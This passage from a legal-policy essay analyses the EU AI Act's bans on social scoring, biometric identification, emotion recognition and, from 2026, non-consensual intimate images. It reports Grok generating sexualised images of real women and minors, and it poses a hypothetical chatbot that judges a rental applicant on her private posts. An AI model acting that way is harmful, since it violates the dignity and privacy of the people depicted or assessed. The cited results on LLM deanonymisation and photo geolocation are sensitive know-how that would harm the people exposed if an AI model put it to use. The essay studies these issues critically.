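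The French case is less extreme and harder to decide. France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores about 13 million households on the risk that they have been overpaid, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for earlier versions of the scoring system and found that a low income, unemployment or a high rent relative to income raised the score. In October 2024 the group and fourteen other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

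The fund collects income and rent data to calculate benefits, so it uses them in the context they came from. The challengers have a stronger argument that the treatment is disproportionate, but the text compares treatment with a person's "social behaviour or its gravity", and being poor is not behaviour whose gravity can be assessed. A claimant could reply that this is why an inspection prompted by poverty is unjustified. The fund could answer that it inspects where overpayments are most likely, and the Commission does regard checking whether benefits are correct as a legitimate aim. The fund probably has the stronger case as long as a high score leads only to a check, but not if officials stop payments before investigating.

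The fund might not need this argument. La Quadrature's analysis describes the model as a logistic regression, a statistical method that may not count as an AI system under the Act. One of Europe's largest scoring systems could therefore escape the ban because of how it works, even though point (c) names no technique.

### Ratings of platform workers

Delivery and taxi apps constantly score their workers. The Commission excludes customers' star ratings of drivers from the ban because averaging human opinions does not necessarily involve AI. The ban does apply if an AI system combines those ratings with other information to evaluate the driver and the ban's other conditions are met.

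Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy partly on reliability and let those with better scores book shifts earlier. A rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost points whether he was lazy, ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that this was discriminatory. Under point (c), the contexts are related because the data and the treatment concern the same job. But giving a sick rider worse shifts for being absent looks unjustified, so the ranking might well breach the ban if it involved an AI system.

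As with credit, a narrower law is clearer. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bans platforms from processing workers' private conversations and requires a human to make any decision to close an account.

### The landlord and the chatbot

Suppose a landlord with three flats asks a general-purpose assistant to search an applicant's online history and tell him whether to rent to her. It finds party photographs, several years of posts supporting a tenants' union, and an old forum comment in which she says she once paid her rent two weeks late. The assistant advises him to choose someone else, and he does.

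A landlord who uses an AI system in letting three flats is a deployer, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional. A student looking for a flatmate would probably fall under the exemption for personal use.

The assistant's advice is a score because it evaluates the applicant and amounts to a label, "do not rent". If the assistant had only listed her posts and left the judgement to the landlord, it would be doubtful whether the list was a score. Her posts and photographs are clearly social behaviour.

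The condition about time is the landlord's best defence. He asked one question, got one answer and keeps no file on her. If the evaluation itself must last for a period, he has not breached the ban. He probably has breached it on the Commission's reading, because the posts cover several years and several parts of her life. That reading is better, because otherwise anyone could avoid the ban by calculating a new score each time and deleting it.

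Losing the flat is unfavourable treatment, and the assistant's advice caused it unless the landlord had already decided to refuse the applicant. Whether the context was unrelated depends on which posts the assistant relied on. She shared the photographs with friends and the union posts with people who cared about housing policy, and neither shows whether she pays her rent. The late payment, however, is relevant to a tenancy. If the assistant relied on that alone, the only question left would be whether refusing her over one late payment years ago was disproportionate, and a landlord with several good applicants could reasonably say it was not.

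So this is social scoring if the photographs or the union posts influenced the result. Proving that would be difficult, since the applicant will probably never learn about the search and a chatbot's stated reasons are not always the ones that determined its answer. The Commission's expectation that deployers justify their scoring would matter a great deal, because the landlord could not show that the assistant had ignored the irrelevant posts.

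The landlord would be liable as deployer even if the assistant's terms of use forbade tenant screening. The provider's liability would depend on its precautions. The Commission expects providers to take feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse. It accepts that they can do little beyond giving instructions and restricting use when a ban depends on a very specific purpose, but it is referring to points (d) to (h), and social scoring is point (c). Expecting more of the provider makes sense here, because the landlord states his purpose in the request. The provider could train the assistant to decline to give a verdict based on someone's private life and to suggest asking for references and proof of income instead. If it had done so and the landlord had got round the refusal, he alone should be liable. If it had done nothing, even after complaints, a regulator would have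 a reasonable case against the provider too, though no court has yet confirmed that Article 5 covers such a provider.

A company that sold the same search as a tenant-screening product would be in a much worse position, because its marketing would show what the product was for.

### Whether a sharper ban would work better

The data protection authorities' complaint about vagueness still applies, because the legislators kept the wording the authorities objected to. In practice the Commission allows most existing scoring. It says credit scoring, insurance underwriting, fraud detection and police work do not breach the ban if they are lawful, use relevant data and treat people proportionately. The ban arguably covers only what other laws already forbid. The GDPR, for example, generally stops organisations from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Point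 (c) adds higher fines and, more importantly, lets a regulator act against the company that sells a scoring system before anyone uses it. But a bank or benefit office that complies with the older laws has little reason to change anything.

The best defence of the vague wording is that a precise one would be easy to evade. If the law banned scores that combine data from three or more areas of life, a developer would use two. If it listed forbidden data, such as nationality, a model could often infer the same thing from a surname or a postcode. And if it banned keeping a central file of scores, like the one people imagine China keeps, it would miss a thousand landlords who ask the same question and could together shut a woman out of a city's rental market without any of them storing a score. Point (c) can cover them because it doesn't specify how the scoring works.

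This defence justifies a broad ban, but a standard like point (c) doesn't help a company or a claimant who needs to know what "disproportionate" means. A possible remedy, based on the laws on consumer credit and platform work, is to keep the general ban and add lists of permitted or forbidden data for particular fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar two-layer structure. Welfare and housing need such lists most, because people can lose their income or their home over a bad score.

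## The bans on biometric identification and emotion recognition

Unlike the ban on social scoring, points (e) to (h) of Article 5 specify means as well as ends. A regulator applying them has to consider what a system does, such as identifying people or reading their moods, but also what data it uses, where it is used and sometimes how quickly it works. Legislators argued longest over point (h), which covers live identification by the police.

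### The police ban, word by word

Point (h) bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Almost every word narrows the ban, as examples from the European Commission's guidelines show:

| Term | Inside the ban's wording | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Running the system | Selling it, or installing cameras that could run it |
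| Real-time | Scanning visitors as they enter a concert | Searching the recording after the concert for someone who caused trouble |
| Remote | Ceiling cameras in a metro station | A ticket gate where passengers deliberately present their faces |
| Biometric | Face, gait, voice, heart rate, odour, typing rhythm | Anything that isn't a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a phone's number |
| Identification | Comparing a face with a watchlist | Checking that a traveller matches her own passport |
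| Publicly accessible space | A shop, a park, a concert hall that sells tickets | A border checkpoint, a prison, an office with badge entry, a chat room |
| Law enforcement | A shopping mall looking for shoplifters on behalf of the police | The same mall looking for them on its own account |

The distinction in the last row matters most in practice. A mall can use the same cameras for its own searches and for police searches, but the ban applies only when it is acting for the police. The GDPR governs the mall's own searches, and regulators have applied it strictly. The Dutch data protection authority stopped a supermarket from scanning customers for shoplifters, and regulators in France and Spain raised similar objections against football clubs.

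The word "identification" causes a different problem. The Commission says that identification requires a reference database of biometric data, but also that following someone can count as identification, because one of the exceptions lets police "localise" suspects. These statements are hard to reconcile for software that follows an unknown man from camera to camera by his gait, because it compares him only with earlier images of himself. The ban would cover it only if a few minutes of stored images count as a reference database.

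The Act doesn't specify how long a delay must be for a search to fall outside "real time". The term includes "limited short delays", so that police can't avoid the ban by pausing briefly before they run the search. The Commission adds that a delay is significant enough to fall outside the term at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data.

### The exceptions

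Police may use live biometric identification for three purposes. They can search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They can also look for suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing police to identify people live. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours.

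The Commission mostly reads the exceptions strictly. In one of its examples, police at a city festival scan everyone who enters against a list of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. This is illegal because it is a broad search in the hope of catching someone. The search may be legal if the police have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to expect him there, although the cameras would still have to scan every other visitor.

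The Future of Privacy Forum calls the exceptions narrow, but Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that the Act failed to ban live identification effectively and still allows broad use of it. The exception for terrorism gives this criticism some support. The Commission would let police use live identification to track several suspected attackers when nobody knows where they will strike. In another example, police use it to find a man running around a park with a knife. They don't appear to know who he is, so it is unclear which stored face they would compare him with, or how this fits the rule that police may only confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual".

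### How governments kept the exceptions

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had the same structure as the final ban but looser exceptions. It would have let police use live biometric identification to find suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a much broader ban in their joint opinion. It would cover all automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose, whether the system used faces, gait, voices, fingerprints, DNA or keystrokes. They also objected to the limit to "real-time" systems, pointing out that a system can identify thousands of people within a few hours and that demonstrators may stay at home even if they expect the police to identify them only afterwards. Reclaim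 Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, also called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

In June 2023 the Parliament voted for much of what they wanted. Its text banned live remote identification in public spaces for everyone, without exceptions. It also banned searches of recorded footage, unless a court had authorised them in connection with a serious crime that had already happened. The governments' position of December 2022 had instead kept the exceptions for the police and extended one of them to threats against critical infrastructure.

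The governments got most of what they wanted. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* reported that the deal of December 2023 departed from the Parliament's support for a full ban. The Parliament did obtain a shorter list of crimes and a higher threshold for the maximum sentence they must carry, and a threat to infrastructure now counts only if it endangers people. The bans on face scraping, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition also came from the Parliament's text, but the negotiators narrowed them. For example, the Parliament would have banned police and border guards from using emotion recognition, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education.

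### The case for banning the technology

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the best-known argument for an outright ban on facial recognition in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. The essay is about the United States, but its argument applies wherever a legislature considers permitting some uses and forbidding others.

Faces are unusual because people can't easily hide or change them, and governments and companies already hold huge collections of named photographs, such as those on driving licences and social media. A state that wanted to follow everyone by gait would first have to record how everyone walks. Police forces can also add facial recognition to their existing camera networks.

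Hartzog and Selinger conclude that limits on use will not last. Once the police have a working system for finding murderers, using it for burglars takes almost no extra effort, and each extension looks small beside the last. Warrants and consent forms would worsen the problem by making the technology seem normal. On this view, a legislature's one good opportunity to stop facial recognition is before the police and the public come to depend on it.

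One of the Commission's examples supports their worry. In it, a city's police put cameras capable of facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The Commission says installing the cameras is legal and only certain uses, such as identifying people indiscriminately, are illegal. Patients can't tell whether the facial recognition software is running, so they may stay away even if the police obey the law.

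The best argument for limiting only some uses is that an outright ban would harm identifiable people. If a kidnapper is driving a child across a city full of cameras, the police could search for the child's face within a defined area for a few hours, but a ban on the technology would forbid this even with a judge's approval. Much of the harm critics describe comes from searches that are indiscriminate, secret or permanent, and a law can forbid those directly. The Dutch supermarket case also shows that regulators can stop particular uses without banning the technology.

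A ban on facial recognition would not cover other ways of identifying people. Hartzog and Selinger could reply that no other method has such large databases and so many sensors ready for use. That reply was strong in 2018, but it gets weaker as other methods become cheaper.

Their prediction that limits will erode is harder to answer, and it bears on who should write the ban. A national parliament that can quickly loosen a limit can repeal an outright ban just as quickly, but it can't repeal an EU regulation. The Act's list of exceptions is therefore more stable than a national list would be, as long as the ban covers the searches that worry people. It doesn't cover many of them, because it applies only to real-time identification and police can usually wait and search recorded footage later.

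### Identification after the event

A police force that films a crowd and searches the recording later does not breach point (h). The Act treats such a search as high-risk and sets conditions for it in Article 26. Police looking for a suspect need permission from a court or a similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. The Commission expected these conditions to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027, apparently including the Article 26 conditions.

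The Act's preamble says live searches are treated more severely because they affect people immediately and leave little opportunity to check or correct a result. An officer who gets a false match on a live feed may stop the wrong person within a minute, while a detective with a recording has time to look for other evidence. Live systems also let police follow someone through a city.

But a recording exposes people to a different danger, because police can search it years later for reasons nobody had thought of when it was made. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration would need to trust every future government that might hold the footage.

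The Commission gives an example in which police compare recorded footage from city cameras with photographs from social media to find the organiser of a protest held without notifying the authorities. It says the AI Act doesn't prohibit this. However, it doubts that the search is "strictly necessary", as the separate EU law on police data requires, and cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate. The protester might therefore win a case under laws other than the AI Act.

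### Hungary's ban on Pride

Hungary soon provided a real case. On 18 March 2025 its parliament passed a fast-track law that effectively banned Pride marches, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (€500) for organisers and participants, according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*. The government presented it as child protection. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, and two other organisations told a UN expert in a joint submission that taking part had become a petty offence, and that the state could collect the fines as taxes without giving people an effective remedy.

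The same law, which parliament passed in one day, let police use facial recognition for all petty offences, including jaywalking, as Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports. Police could previously use it only for petty offences that carried a possible custodial sentence. Hartzog and Selinger predicted this kind of extension.

Whether the law falls within point (h) depends first on whether the police use facial recognition live or on recorded video. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes the use as live, but Civic Space Watch says identification often relies on video footage from protests. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European legal centre for non-profit groups, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Prides in Budapest and Pécs. The vans suggest live use but don't prove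 it, because the police could have recorded video in them and searched it later.

None of the exceptions would allow police to identify people live at a banned march. Joining one is not among the sixteen serious crimes, and the penalty is a fine. If police searched the footage a week later instead, point (h) would not apply, although the marcher would receive the same fine.

Searches made after a short delay are hard to classify. Suppose an officer photographs a marcher and sends the picture to an office that compares it with official photographs, and he receives her name twenty minutes later. Under the Commission's test, the delay is significant once she has probably left the place where he took the picture. If "the place" means the street corner, she left it within minutes, and police could avoid the ban by waiting a quarter of an hour. If it means the whole march, she is still there and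 the search is live. The second reading is better, since the Act treats searches with short delays as live to prevent such avoidance, but the Commission doesn't discuss moving crowds and no court has decided the question.

Hungary could also argue that fining marchers isn't "law enforcement", but this would probably fail. The argument would be that the Act defines the term by criminal offences and threats to public security, and Hungarian law doesn't classify a petty offence as a crime. If that were accepted, police would have more freedom to identify people suspected of petty offences than people suspected of serious crimes. In discussing the ban on crime prediction, the Commission notes that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, based on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the national label. A fine meant to punish people and deter them from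 assembling looks criminal by that standard.

The EU did not test any of these arguments in court. Heise's *Pride parades* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law. More than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate, but ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged a year later.

Hungarian politics then changed faster than the law. Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election to the Tisza Party, which won 141 of 199 seats, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). That month the Court of Justice ruled against the child protection provision on which the ban on Pride relied. In June, prosecutors dropped charges against a mayor and an activist who helped organise the 2025 events, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) reports. The police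 accepted the 2026 Budapest march.

The rules on facial recognition were still in force that month. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that six organisations asked the new government to restore the old limits and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. They said the obvious aim of the 2025 change was to frighten people away from the marches.

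In September the government introduced a child protection bill that would amend six laws. *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (Ancsy, 2026) lists the six, which include neither the law on assemblies nor the one on facial recognition. In October Parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the Orbán-era legislation, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). The power to identify any petty offender by face may therefore have outlasted the campaign against Pride that produced it.

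### Scraping faces from the internet

Point (e) specifies its technique more closely than any other ban. It covers AI systems that build up face databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Scraping means collecting data automatically with software, and the Commission compares the untargeted kind to a vacuum cleaner that absorbs as much as possible without looking for anyone in particular. The Commission's main example is a company that scrapes faces from social media and lets customers upload a photograph to find a match. This company closely resembles the American firm Clearview AI.

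Each element of the definition narrows the ban. It does not cover collections of voice samples, scraping without AI, or databases that a company built before February 2025 and no longer expands with AI scraping. It also does not cover systems that search the internet for matches to one person's picture, because the Commission considers such searches targeted and doubts that the results form a database. A customer trying to identify a stranger may see no difference between such a system and Clearview's.

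The Commission applies the ban to a company that scrapes one group of people at a time, describing each search as targeted, if it ends up with the same database as a company that scraped everyone at once. Judging by the result makes the definition harder to evade but less precise, and precision was the main advantage of naming a technique.

The narrowness of point (e) matters less than it might elsewhere, because EU data protection law already covers much of what the ban leaves out. According to the Commission, untargeted scraping to build a face database has no legal basis under that law. A narrow ban can also be clearer to a developer who scrapes photographs to train an image generator. The Commission places this outside point (e) because the generator doesn't recognise real people.

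### Inferring beliefs and emotions

Point (g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits, such as race, religion or political opinions. It exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, for instance to check that a training set represents every ethnic group.

The ban in point (g) covers inferences from people's bodies but not from their belongings. The Commission says that a system that guesses people's religion from their faces or tattoos is illegal, but that sorting them by headscarves, crosses or social media activity isn't biometric categorisation. An employer who wanted to know which applicants were Muslim would learn more from a headscarf than from a face. Point (g) doesn't forbid sorting applicants by headscarf, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, may.

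In one respect the wording works better than a capability threshold would. The Commission applies it to a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's race from their voice, so nobody has to show that the system works. Software that guesses beliefs from faces may be little better than chance, and people may still lose jobs because of it. A ban limited to systems with a proven ability would not protect them.

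Point (f), on emotions at work and in education, refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission nevertheless limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, because the Act defines "emotion recognition system" that way elsewhere and the Commission wants the rules to be consistent. A court could disagree, since the legislators used the defined term in other provisions but not here.

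On the Commission's reading, whether the ban on emotion recognition applies can depend on which data the software analyses. If an employee types "that's fine" to her manager, the ban does not cover software that infers annoyance from her choice of words, but it does cover software that infers it from the rhythm of her typing, because keystrokes are biometric data.

The other limits are easier to apply:

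- Noting that a newsreader smiled is not emotion recognition, but concluding that she is happy is.
- Pain and fatigue are physical states, so an employer may use a system that detects when a driver is tired.
- The ban protects employees but not customers, so a call centre may track its callers' anger by voice.
- Job applicants count as workers, and people applying to a school or university have the same protection as its students.
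- The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices. It doesn't cover general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression.

The legislators gave two reasons for the ban. They doubted the science of emotion recognition, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they worried about the power that employers and schools have over people. The scientific doubts mostly concern faces and voices, so they are a fair reason to single out biometric data. The worry about power applies just as much to an employer who infers moods from written messages.

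### The same results without biometric data

General-purpose models have made it much less reasonable to assume that identifying strangers or monitoring moods on a large scale requires biometric software. A drafter could reasonably have assumed this in 2021.

Photographs can reveal where someone is even if they show no face. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs and asked where each was taken. It located 60% of them to within a mile, and was less accurate when the most revealing parts of the pictures were hidden. Grainge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on ordinary street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media, which are the kind a stalker or a police officer is most likely to have. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these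 figures probably understate what is possible now.

Writing can reveal who someone is. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person, using only what people had written. One test matched users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with LinkedIn profiles, and others matched Reddit accounts. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the best LLM-based method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

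The experiment needed accounts whose owners the researchers could confirm, and those owners may be easier to identify than people who hide carefully. If the police relied on such a system, an error rate of one in ten would also put about 100 wrong names on a list of 1,000 supposed dissidents. But point (h) would not apply even if the system made no errors, because online accounts are not in a "publicly accessible space" and the words people choose are not biometric data under the Commission's approach to emotion recognition.

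Language models can also infer personal characteristics like those that concerned the drafters of point (g). *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. Point (g) doesn't list any of those three traits. It does list political opinions, which people often state in their posts, but inferring them from posts doesn't breach the ban because posts aren't biometric data.

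The evidence on emotions is less direct. Rathje and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models to rate the sentiment, emotions and other psychological features of 47,925 tweets and headlines in 12 languages. The ratings correlated with those of human readers at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for the older method of counting emotional words. This measures agreement about what a text expresses, which may differ from what its writer felt. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence based on written scenarios. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for people. That shows a good understanding of emotions in general, but not that a model can tell from three short messages that an accountant is unhappy.

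An employer may not need much accuracy. A manager could give an assistant a month of his team's messages and ask who seems resentful. If he did the same with recordings of their video calls, and the assistant used their faces or voices, he would breach point (f). On the Commission's reading, using the messages would not breach it, although his employees would have the same reason to object.

Dropping the biometric condition and banning the function would close this gap but cover far too much. A language model that helps an employee answer an angry email from a colleague has to recognise that the colleague is angry, so a ban on inferring emotions at work would cover any good writing assistant. Similarly, a ban on identifying people online by any means would cover a journalist who exposes a network of fake accounts. The biometric condition has the real advantage of excluding these cases from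 the ban, though it also excludes the resentful manager's.

A better remedy would name the function and limit who may use it on whom. The EU has already done this for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive forbids delivery and taxi apps from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether the data come from a face, a voice or a text message. It also forbids them from inferring workers' political opinions or religious beliefs, whether or not the data are biometric. A delivery app therefore can't legally scan a courier's messages for signs of resentment, but an office worker whose employer does the same has to rely on general data protection and employment law.

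## General-purpose models and the 2026 ban on intimate images made without consent

The rule that protects platform workers specifies a function and the companies that may not perform it, but it doesn't cover what an AI developer should do about customers who misuse its model. That question is especially pressing for nudification, which means turning an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. A ban on only the systems intended for nudification would miss general-purpose image models, but a ban on every system capable of it would cover nearly all good image models, because software that can draw convincing skin and faces can usually draw a particular person undressed.

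In its February 2025 guidelines on the original eight bans, the Commission expected providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate, and to forbid prohibited uses in their terms. But the guidelines are not binding, and none of the eight bans covered nude images. In 2026 legislators added a ban on intimate images made without consent and wrote a test of the provider's safeguards into the statute.

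### From the Grok scandal to a new law

Nudification apps had been spreading for years before the ban. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes how a customer signs up with an email address, uploads a portrait and gets the first few nudes free. According to Euronews (2026), the EU treated the images mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the ban, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

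Then Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, started doing the same thing. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) traces the scandal to late December 2025, when Grok gained the ability to edit pictures. Users made sexualised images of women and girls and shared them on X. Authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports thousands of nude images, some of minors. X later blocked Grok from undressing real people in images, which suggests that it could have done so from the start.

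Those two laws govern how platforms deal with illegal content and how companies handle personal data. To ban the tools themselves, the EU had to amend Article 5 through new legislation. The Commission can update the Act's list of high-risk uses on its own, but only the Parliament and the Council can change the list of bans. Article 112 requires the Commission to review that list every year and report to them.

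The original Act had taken three years to pass, but this time a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. MEPs and campaigners took up the idea of adding a ban. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes how the organisation and six other child protection groups called for a worldwide ban on nudification apps, and how the omnibus gave them a chance to pursue a ban in the EU.

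The Council's draft of 13 March 2026 prohibited AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual and intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The Parliament had approved a similar prohibition in its own draft, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' news brief *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026). The negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that both institutions meant to adopt it before 2 August, when the high-risk duties they were postponing would otherwise have taken effect.

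They met that deadline. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July as Regulation 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July. Companies then had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

The EU went from a scandal to a law in about seven months, with the ban applying after eleven. That speed doesn't show that legislators will generally keep Article 5 up to date, because they already had a bill open, had to finish it by a deadline, and were responding to harm whose victims the whole public could recognise. The manager who asks a chatbot which of his staff seem resentful has caused no comparable scandal, and the next gap may appear when no bill is pending.

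### What the two new points cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) inserts two points into Article 5. Point (ba) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates images, video, audio or similar material that meets all of these conditions:

- The material is realistic. Only the person has to look or sound credible, so a convincing nude of a colleague standing on the moon counts, but a cartoon of her doesn't.
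- It depicts an identifiable person, which leaves out nudes of people who don't exist.
- It shows the person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The preamble lists the parts: genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.
- The person has not given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent to that particular generation or manipulation. Having once posed for a nude photograph is therefore not enough.

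This definition is based on function and names no technique, so it should still apply when something replaces today's image generators. Unlike the ban on manipulation, it does not separately require harm, because the legislators regard the material as sexual violence in itself.

The list of body parts makes the ban precise but excludes some of the images made on X, where many Grok users asked for pictures of women in bikinis. A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside point (ba) unless it exposes one of the listed parts, even if she finds it humiliating. The legislators accepted this partly to protect ordinary products, such as apps that let shoppers try on clothes.

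The ban treats existing intimate material as "manipulated" only if an edit exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a nude photograph or replacing its background does not meet this definition, although sharing the photograph may still be a crime.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. It applies regardless of consent and even if the child is not identifiable. It does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police investigating a crime. The preamble extends this exception to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Testers need the exception because they can't check whether a filter blocks such material without trying to produce it. Point (ba) has no equivalent exception, but people testing for nudification can use photographs of consenting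 adults.

### When a provider or a user breaks the ban

On its own, point (ba) could cover any system that has ever produced such an image. A new paragraph, 1a, narrows both points by setting different conditions for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban, whatever the system's purpose, if both of the following are true:

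1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and nobody has to make a significant technical modification to get it.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The first condition is a capability threshold with two limits: "reproducible" presumably excludes a single freak result, and the phrase about modification excludes abilities that someone else has to add. The second condition concerns the provider's conduct. It answers the main complaint about capability thresholds, that they punish a company for building a good general tool. Providers may keep developing the technical capability to generate and manipulate images, as the preamble makes explicit, but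 they may not release it without protection.

The preamble also suggests possible protections. A developer can remove unsuitable pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter both requests and finished images. It can also watch for abusive accounts and give victims a way to report what happened.

This combination means vendors gain much less by disguising a product's purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned of stalking software sold as child trackers. A company that relabels a nudification app as a "creative photo editor" may escape the part of the ban about intended purpose, but it would still have to explain why the app generates nude images of anyone on request.

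Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image model to draw landscapes does not break it, even if the model produces a nude by accident. Someone who bypasses a well-protected model's safeguards to make a nude image of a colleague without consent does break it, if the Act treats that person as a deployer.

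The rule on use misses a large share of the people who make intimate images without consent, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A schoolboy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is exempt, for example. Criminal law has to deal with these cases. An EU directive of 2024 on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing such images where serious harm is likely, but gives them until June 2027. For now, the AI Act's protection depends mostly on what providers do.

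### An app, a chatbot and a downloadable model

The following table applies three possible tests to suppliers of image software. Two rows concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so anyone can download and run it on their own computer.

| System | Ban by intended purpose | Ban by capability | The 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing people | Covered | Covered | Covered |
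| "Photo editor" that undresses anyone whose uploader ticks a box | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| General chatbot that edits pictures, with hardly any filters | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| The same chatbot with state-of-the-art filters | Missed | Covered, if the filters sometimes fail | Probably lawful |
| Open-weight model whose filter users can delete in a minute | Missed | Covered | Doubtful |
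| Open-weight model that users must retrain to get nudes | Missed | Depends on the test | Probably lawful |

Dedicated nudification apps should be the easiest case for the ban. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main attempt at compliance appeared to be a tick box or pop-up where the person uploading a photograph confirms that they have consent.

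Under the preamble, a system intended for intimate images must include a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box ticked by the uploader is not evidence of that person's consent. A service for adult performers could perhaps meet the requirement by checking identity documents and comparing them with the pictures.

Mantzarlis also uploaded a realistic AI-generated portrait to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. This strongly suggests that the sites weren't verifying the consent of the person depicted, since that person didn't exist. The test doesn't prove ten violations, however, because the ban protects identifiable people. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to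 test them with real pictures donated for the purpose.

A company that hosts a general-purpose model is better able to prevent misuse because it can see requests as they arrive and change its filters overnight. Grok, as it worked at the turn of the year, would probably have failed the new test. Misuse of an editing tool inside a social network full of photographs was foreseeable, and thousands of results showed that it was reproducible.

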